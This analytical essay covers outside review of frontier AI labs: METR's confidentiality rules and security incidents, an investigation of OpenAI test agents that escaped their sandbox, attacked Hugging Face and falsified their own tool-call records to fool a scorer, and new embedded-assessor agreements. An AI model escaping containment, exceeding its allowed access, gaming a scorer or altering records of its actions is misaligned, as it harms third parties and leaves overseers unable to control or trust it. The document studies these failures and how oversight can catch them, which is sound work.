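METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level. When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or see its replies, and they use a secret copy of METR's software. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

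The policy covers leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a meeting title that can appear on the screen outside a conference room. A researcher who says "we don't have access to that one" reveals something about the others, and a bet on a public prediction market might also reveal confidential information. Staff may comment on a company using only public information, and must avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no laboratory is close to a certain ability. As a result, a METR employee who knows from confidential work that a popular claim about AI is wrong may be unable to correct it.

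Two incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. METR (2026) describes what was at stake on a simpler four-category scale: published data, access to public models, access to private models or hidden chains of thought, and highly sensitive matters such as training methods and release dates.

The first incident began in March, when a researcher with no access to the two most sensitive categories ran some AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the software, much of which AI had written, silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert staff, and METR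 could not set a spending limit on the key. Staff were also used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from their own tests.

Restricting the researcher's permissions worked, since the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could pay to use. A key that expired every hour might not have stopped the theft, because the attacker also had lasting access to the server and could perhaps have taken each new key as it arrived. A usage limit would have been more reliable. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines.

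In May, after a tip-off, METR watched attackers search its public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents for much of the search. The attackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. During the same period, a bug in METR's own public transcript viewer, which let visitors query a database, could have exposed unpublished results. The database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but it accidentally included some outputs from the third category. METR had taken the viewer's query service down early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug, reported it and received a reward.

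METR believes that nobody stole the sensitive outputs. The attackers had tried the query service in passing, but there was no evidence that they found the bug. To steal the outputs, they would also have had to locate and download the right transcripts without triggering an error. The account is credible, and an outside security firm, Calif, was involved in the response. Still, METR was now asking companies and the public to accept a conclusion drawn from logs they had not seen. Before publishing the account, METR showed it to several of the companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their comments.

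The May database points to a weakness that an access agreement can address. METR had sound rules for separating sensitive transcripts from the rest, but a few ended up in the wrong place, where the rules no longer protected them. If a company keeps the transcripts on its own machines and lets reviewers read them there, reviewers have no copies to misfile. If they need copies, for instance to run their own analysis, a deletion deadline limits how long a misfiled copy can stay exposed. METR has since moved its public services to a separate system, so that a fault in one of them cannot reach internal data, and made its credentials expire sooner.

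## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and some used flaws in that store to reach the internet. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and took over parts of the platform's systems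 between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### The terms

Eight days after the announcement, three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices to examine what the agents had written and done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published the terms of their access along with their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

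| Field | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who | Three named researchers |
| Which records | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI collected for them, with raw chains of thought; no direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the research model |
| For what question | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July |
| From when to when | Two days from the evening of 29 July, later extended by 5–6 August and 15–16 August |
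| Where | On OpenAI's premises, with some drafting elsewhere |
| What may leave | A public report with up to thirty raw excerpts of reasoning, after OpenAI had redacted any non-public information it chose |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free API credits |

OpenAI chose the dates, which ran from the day an agent first gained administrator access to the package store to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. Six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have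 done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response.

METR used the credits to run AI models that read the evidence, so the credits were not income. However, the review could not have covered so much material without them, and OpenAI controlled the supply.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the scope and terms. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text marks it. The marked redactions include how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which bears directly on the first question. Redaction also affected some figures. The reviewers warn that they may have rounded the counts in a chart of how often the agents' environments reset, and they deliberately do not describe how.

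The private report for OpenAI contained more than a hundred raw excerpts of reasoning. The public version could quote at most thirty, so the reviewers paraphrased many of the others and marked the phrases they were unsure how to interpret. They left out one passage, about whether a falsified record would fool the scorer, because it was not among the thirty and was too ambiguous to paraphrase. A limit on quotations can therefore favour clear and dramatic passages over ambiguous ones, which outside readers might have interpreted differently.

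Working on site also meant that the reviewers could not go back to the transcripts to check episodes they added to the report after leaving the building. They could not confirm, for example, whether an agent that agreed to ruin its own task for the others' benefit did so. A final half-day on site, with a list of points to check, might have settled several of these doubts.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

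The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last planned day, the full set of messages. OpenAI had found these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address.

A search like this works well for finding attackers, but it is a poor way to estimate how common attacking was. The first draft of the Hugging Face report said the reviewers could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

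On 3 August, the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. OpenAI replied that gathering it would take substantial extra time, and chose to continue with the existing transcripts as long as the report stated their limits. During the second visit, the reviewers estimated how much was missing. They took a random sample of messages, picked out the 15 about the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, but found only three. OpenAI then ran a larger check, which confirmed that most of the attackers' activity was missing, and invited the reviewers back.

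For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the main message board. This search, close to one the reviewers had proposed, returned 1,196 transcripts. The reviewers had about 1,300 in total, including the earlier set, which partly overlapped. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, which they had pieced together from 1.2 million fragments.

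The new transcripts let the reviewers estimate what share of the board's users joined the attack, because the search no longer selected agents for having attacked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, more than 90% took part. The reviewers also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they corrected a basic misreading. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a group project, but it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others.

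If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public report would have been based on less than half of the relevant activity and included no confirmed cases of falsified records. The extra visits were OpenAI's most valuable concession, but it was free to refuse them. An agreement could instead entitle reviewers to more records and time whenever a coverage check shows that a large part is missing.

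### What a sample of 100 messages can show

The reviewers repeated the coverage check on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages posted on the main board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages, found only the probable author for six, and could not trace one. Most of the six came from periods missing from a transcript, either because a reset had wiped them or because the transcript had already broken off.

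| Who checked | Transcripts searched | Messages checked | Traced to an agent | Range for the true share, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, second visit | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI, closer search | About 285 | The same 15 | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| OpenAI, larger sample | About 285 | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Reviewers, third visit | About 1,300 | 100 of all kinds | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to nearly 100% |

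The last column gives the uncertainty that comes from checking only a sample. With 15 messages the range is so wide that the first check could show little more than that a lot was probably missing. With 100, the estimate is much firmer. If the transcripts covered the authors of a share p of all messages, the chance of failing to trace at most one message in 100 would be

p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × (1 − p) × p⁹⁹.

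For p = 0.90, this is about 0.03%, so the check practically rules out a gap of 10%. For p = 0.95 it is 3.7%, and for p = 0.97 it is 19%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is a fair best guess, but the sample alone cannot quite rule out a share of 95%. There were about 63,000 messages apart from files, so a gap of 3% would be nearly 1,900 messages.

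The 93 exact matches also give an estimate of how much of the activity itself survives in the transcripts. The range is 86% to 97%, which fits the reviewers' estimate of a bit over 90%.

This check samples messages, so it is bad at detecting missed agents that posted little. If the search had missed 100 agents that each posted five times, their 500 messages would make up 0.8% of the total, and a random sample of 100 messages would include none of them 45% of the time. Sampling agents' names from the board would have been a better test, because an agent that posted five times would be as likely to be selected as one that posted hundreds of times.

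The check did not cover messages that the agents sent through other parts of the package store or through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of their unauthorised messages within the store, which the reviewers found plausible but did not investigate carefully. The matching could also contain errors. OpenAI's closer search found twice as many authors for the same 15 messages, and an agent told to keep trying might also have accepted some false matches.

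### Missing and altered records

Most transcripts were missing small pieces. When an agent's environment reset, it went back to an earlier state and the latest part of the transcript disappeared. The reviewers estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but an estimate could be off by hours where clock readings were rare. The order of events over a day is therefore fairly reliable, but the estimates are not reliable enough to support a claim that one agent made a discovery minutes before another.

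A more serious problem is that agents falsified the record of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a harmless test command returned the wrong word, and the agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. All the cases the reviewers found were small and obvious experiments, and they found no sign that the agents had used the technique on a larger scale.

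The true number is probably higher, since the automated search missed at least one case the reviewers already knew about. Skilful falsification would also be harder to find, so finding no serious cases is weaker evidence than finding 96 minor ones. The reviewers' best argument is that if the agents had gone on to alter records more ambitiously, the reviewers would have expected to see some cases of intermediate seriousness, and they saw none.

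Tool calls are good evidence of what an agent did only if the agent cannot alter the record. Hashing a finished transcript would not reveal false entries the agent had already made. A reviewer needs a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as a log kept by the company that received the calls. Hugging Face had such records for its side of the attack, and its published timeline agrees with the transcripts about when the agents lost access.

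The chain of thought helped expose the false tool calls. The agents showed great interest in altering the record of their actions, but a search found no attempts to manipulate their written reasoning. This is a reason to give reviewers the raw reasoning text, even though a model's reasoning can mislead in other ways.

The message board might have changed too. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained extensive control over the system that held it. The reviewers saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages during the period they studied. They thought later changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. The dates OpenAI chose for the review ended on 13 July, so the reviewers had no transcripts from 19 July and could not fully check even the messages from the period they studied.

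The reviewers also relied on OpenAI's assurances at several points. OpenAI formally stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI gave a similar assurance that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript.

### AI agents as readers of evidence

Three people could not have read this material themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 36 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of only one million tokens each.

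The reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Safety filters against hacking interfered with the work until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the agents' reading limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A rate limit that protects records from bulk copying can also prevent a reviewer from finishing, so an agreement for a review this large has to set the limit high enough for the reading to be completed.

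The AI agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. For each, they listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, producing well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers read selected passages and checked what they could, but had no time to use much of the output from several searches, including the one on teamwork.

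They caught several errors. One AI agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, relays Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The reviewers found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is more worrying than random error because it skews Sol's accounts in one direction. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had a second AI agent look at the case, it suggested that Sol had, if anything, exaggerated the problem, because other agents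 had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception by Sol. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected them. The concern is reasonable, since instances of the same model had helped other agents do things they recognised as unwanted. The favourable summaries do not show that Sol was being deceptive, because poor judgement would produce them too.

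Some findings depend on Sol much more than others do. Anyone with the records could use a simple text search to check the number of messages or which transcripts mention the board. The figure of 700 attackers comes from Sol's classifications, but most cases involve visible actions. The account of motives is less certain. Sol examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The reviewers had no time to inspect these labels closely and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

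Claims that something rarely happened are even weaker. Sol found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did, and only rare, weak signs of agents planning to hide from people. A search that missed such passages would also find few of them. To measure how often Sol missed them, the reviewers could have read a random sample of the passages it had not flagged.

A second reading by a different company's model would also have helped. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked whether OpenAI's terms allowed this. A company may refuse to send transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a model with public weights on its own machines. Two unrelated models could still make the same mistakes, but they would be less likely to share a bias towards Sol.

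### The dispute over scope

The review drew criticism immediately. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Several LessWrong readers thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite its authors back.

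A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, objects that OpenAI dictated the outside review's terms and allowed data on only one week. The official period was longer, but almost every transcript came from a single week. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report. When a member of Congress asked for the logs, OpenAI pointed to the outside review and other published material. Representative Casar's office called this insufficient. A company can thus cite a limited review when it declines a request for the records themselves.

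The reviewers saw the arrangement as a strong precedent. They stressed that OpenAI had brought them in during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they asked. The comparison with air crashes is also partly favourable to OpenAI, because no law required it to let anyone in. Without the review, the public would have had only the company's account.

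OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as part of the agents' effort to solve their tasks, but the reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to disguise how they had obtained them. OpenAI let this arguably more troubling explanation stand, which is evidence that it did not control the reviewers' conclusions. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a finding against its own staff, because the agreed questions were unlikely to produce one.

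OpenAI's technical report describes much that those questions did not cover. On 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The research model had also trained while an earlier message board was available, so it may have learned to use message boards then. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access to the package store. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of these events. The outside reviewers examined what the agents did in the week of the attack, but not how the company had missed the warnings.

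Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the prompt told each agent to use one particular weakness in the target software and warned that other methods would fail, but they do not reproduce the text. Readers therefore cannot judge whether the prompt's wording encouraged the agents to go further, even though that question is within the scope.

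The reviewers acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report would discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their main claims. They do not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot tell whether the pressure affected only minor wording or also which redactions they disputed. Cotra's later view that the report came close to her standard for published evidence needs some caution, because she was assessing her own work.

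Kahn proposes a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. This would remove most of the fear of losing access, since the company could not choose whether to cooperate next time. That power alone would not have solved the problems of reading 1,300 long transcripts or recovering the parts that resets had wiped.

### A fuller investigation

METR had described a more ambitious kind of review in July, before this one began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would first establish what happened, then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address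 the cause.

| What METR proposed | What the Hugging Face reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
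| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None |
| For the most thorough investigations, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

Reviewers would probably learn the most from running the research model. Transcripts show that agents with impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face, but not whether they would have done so with solvable tasks, without the message board or under clearer instructions. By rerunning the model, a reviewer could change one of these conditions at a time. The reviewer could then search the training data for evidence of whether OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour earlier.

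For such tests, researchers would need a much safer sealed environment before running the model again, because it has already broken out of one. Retraining a large model without part of its data is expensive, and the result may be hard to interpret if several parts of the training contributed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing a narrower one first to establish basic facts. The August report fits that description if a second stage follows.

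Some of the evidence for a second stage may still exist. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and blocked access even for its own researchers. It did not tell them that it had deleted the model. It is less clear whether the early messages survive. The reviewers understood that they were erased when OpenAI switched to a fresh package store on 6 July, but OpenAI states in its technical report that it preserved the old store's data when it took the system offline on 5 July. If the preserved data includes the message board, it could show how the agents' cooperation developed before the week that outsiders were allowed to study.

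## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack visited OpenAI for six days. An embedded assessor works on the company's premises for weeks or months, using its equipment, but is still employed by an outside organisation. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to host such assessors and give them the kind of access employees have.

### What became of the pledges

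Anthropic acted first and began giving a METR team such access during the acceleration assessment, though it could still refuse individual requests. Anthropic heavily redacted that assessment, so the pledge expanded what a few outsiders could see more than what they could tell others.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. OpenAI has since committed to less. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these principles give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish, and let companies ask for redactions. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed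 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An auditor who read only the company's documents, as METR did for one review in 2025, would seem to satisfy that wording.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they fulfil the accord, but reads the omission as a retreat from Altman's pledge, which was the stronger promise.

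### Why assessors want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The harm it can do in that time depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover all its uses and on how staff respond to warnings. A three-week pilot at OpenAI in the summer had already found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

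Apollo's tests of a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra show how little assessors can establish in a short visit. Apollo had three days with the model and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

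Astra's written suspicions that it was being tested cannot alone explain the drop in its rate on the label-falsifying test. If Astra wrote down a suspicion in 51% of runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other runs would be 0.17% ÷ 0.49, or about 0.35%, which is still about a hundredth of Sol's. Astra may have recognised the test in other runs without writing so, or it may really have improved, and three days of testing could not separate those explanations. Transcripts of Astra's work inside OpenAI would be better evidence.

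METR (2026) described the same difficulty in June, when it assessed Sol. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which models tried to deceive people, get around restrictions or have another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models showed much less of this behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said no traditional pre-release test could rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

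### The four agreements

The four organisations are looking at different parts of the process. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries tasks and a program rewards the attempts that score well. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

| Assessor | Question | Records and models | Extent | Publication |
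|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | For the first stage: selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them | Six people for four months | Two public reports, subject to redaction requests |
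| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | One public report on released models only, subject to redaction requests |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | That run only in the first phase; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | Under OpenAI's protocol on publication and disclosure periods |
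| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's software | Interpretability researchers embedded at OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement calls for the most staff time, roughly 500 working days if all six people work full-time. The Hugging Face reviewers had a combined 18 working days on OpenAI's premises, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 140.

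OpenAI has broken Apollo's question into four claims for the team to check: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a reader could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model undermining the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The claims fit OpenAI's September principles, which call for assessors to examine safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing an activity's risks adequately, and each claim in it must be specific enough to test against evidence.

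The claim about internal use will be the hardest to support. Given the incidents that METR described in June, it would be difficult to defend for OpenAI's models in general, so it needs to be limited to particular models and dates. Even then, Apollo could not prove it by sampling. If the team read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and recognised every attempt, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 attempts in a million runs. OpenAI is also giving Apollo the behaviour that its monitors flagged, which is a good place to look for attempts but cannot show how many the monitors missed.

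METR's assessment comes closer to addressing how training produced the agents' behaviour, a question OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face review. With several checkpoints from one run, METR can look for when a bad habit appeared and then read the training transcripts from around that time. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR would set its own priorities within the selected run and choose its own searches and experiments. This gives METR more freedom than the Hugging Face reviewers had with their seven agreed questions, although it could not investigate a habit that arose in a different run.

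Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is assessing OpenAI's tests more than its models. A company that relies on a test to detect deception needs to know how often the test fails, and the staff who wrote it may not notice what it misses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team may also run some of its own tests on the same models. Those tests could find deception that OpenAI's tests missed.

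Goodfire, which studies the computation inside models, may get the deepest technical access of the four, but its work is the least like an audit. OpenAI names its own researchers as the main readers and says they will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should give it less weight as an outside check than the work of the other three.

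Transluce gives the clearest account of payment and staffing. It accepts no fee, while OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desk space. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company previously offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and never made payment depend on the result.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team before the work starts, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reason to check the people it lets into its offices, but "confidentiality" is broad enough to exclude someone who has criticised the company using leaked information. It would help if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI turned down and on which of the three grounds.

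### Asking for more access

Transluce can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce may publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo also has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, including the questions it could not assess.

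OpenAI's standard terms were much more secretive a year earlier. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 classed "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. An assessor bound by that clause would have needed permission to tell readers how limited its access had been. The new right puts almost none of OpenAI's trade secrets at risk, and it gives the company a reason to hesitate before refusing a reasonable request.

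Publishing refusals helps only if assessors know what to ask for. In the invented review of the repairs agent, the reviewers might never request the minutes of a meeting where managers discussed split bookings, because nobody had told them about it. The housing association could then truthfully report that it had granted every request. Employees usually learn that such documents exist by talking to colleagues or searching the company's messages, so limiting assessors' ability to do either also weakens their right to request documents.

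Transluce's six-week pilot includes the winter holidays and ends in mid-January. If OpenAI took ten days to answer a request, about a quarter of the pilot would pass before the team could use the material. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for replies, but it could include waiting times in its list of requests, which would show whether any delays were long enough to amount to refusals.

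### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

The terms excerpted in 2025 required OpenAI's written approval before any publication. The new terms are better for assessors. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI can read it in advance and "request" redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's agreement also bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

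It is unclear how much protection the word "request" gives. Transluce expects that redactions could limit the evidence it can share, so it does not seem to think it can freely ignore OpenAI's requests. The grounds for redaction are also broad, since most of what an embedded assessor sees is non-public by definition. Apollo's exception for unfavourable findings would stop OpenAI from openly censoring a damaging finding, but such a finding usually rests on confidential details, and OpenAI could object to those instead. Readers would then get Apollo's conclusion and its explanation of how much the cuts weakened that conclusion, but not the evidence, which would leave them in much the same position as readers of METR's acceleration assessment.

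Transluce's agreement is stricter about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one but cannot publish any results related to it. Suppose OpenAI's test catches 90% of deceptive answers from released models and 40% from the internal one. Transluce could publish the 90% figure, but the more important 40% figure would go to OpenAI and to a committee of its foundation's board, which receives the complete report. Readers who did not know about the restriction would greatly overestimate how well the test works.

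Transluce is allowed to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. But in this example, even a remark that the test did worse on some models might count as a result about the internal model. Transluce would be safest stating beside every published figure that it applies to released models and may not hold for others.

This restriction would have removed most of the substance from the Hugging Face report, because most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. Competitors could learn from details of an internal model what OpenAI will release next and how far ahead it is. That is a reason to delay publication or leave out scores that reveal the model's abilities, but a weaker reason to withhold the failure rate of a safety test.

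The 2025 excerpts suggest one way to soften the rule. They defined a non-public model as one that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, so results could lose this protection once the model came out. If Transluce's agreement works the same way, the public might eventually see the missing figure, but results about a research model that OpenAI never released would stay secret.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, these give an organisation time to repair a weakness before anyone describes it publicly. A delay makes sense if Apollo finds a way for an agent to avoid monitoring, since publishing the method immediately could help someone use it. There is less reason to delay a finding about a past event, such as a monitor being switched off in May, because no repair can change what happened.

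### Conversations with staff

The people who run a system often know about failures that don't appear in documents describing how it should work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

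Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation turns substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That option helps when Apollo knows whom it wants to interview, but does little for an engineer who wants to report a problem without a manager finding out.

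Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at the housing association tells the reviewers that the spending check looks at one booking at a time, and that managers have known this since January. The reviewers can use the tool calls to confirm how the check works, and can publish that without anyone's help. They have no record of what managers knew, so they can publish that part only if the association is willing to confirm it. The rule therefore most restricts claims about what a company knew and when, which were also outside the scope of the Hugging Face review.

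Attestation requires someone at the company to check a fact and take responsibility for it. This is useful because employees can misunderstand one another's work, as METR found at Anthropic in 2025. Readers can also rely on a formal statement more than on an anonymous remark. But a refusal to attest could mean that the fact is false, that it is true and embarrassing, or that nobody had time to check. Requiring OpenAI to give Apollo a reason for any refusal, and letting Apollo publish it, could remove much of this doubt.

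### Appeals and conflicts of interest

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

The committee is a useful judge in one respect, because it will have the unredacted report and can compare it with what OpenAI wants the public to read. It could notice that a cut described as protecting a trade secret mainly hides a failed test. But it belongs to OpenAI's foundation, and Transluce does not say that the committee must answer by a certain date or publish its decision. Someone outside both organisations would have to trust that the committee is independent. Transluce's strongest leverage may be its right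 to tell readers that a disagreement over restrictions affected its conclusions.

The protocols also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period usually requires people to wait before moving between a reviewing organization and the company it reviews, so that reviewers don't go easy on a future employer. This is a real risk in such a small field. For instance, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and later joined OpenAI's safety staff.

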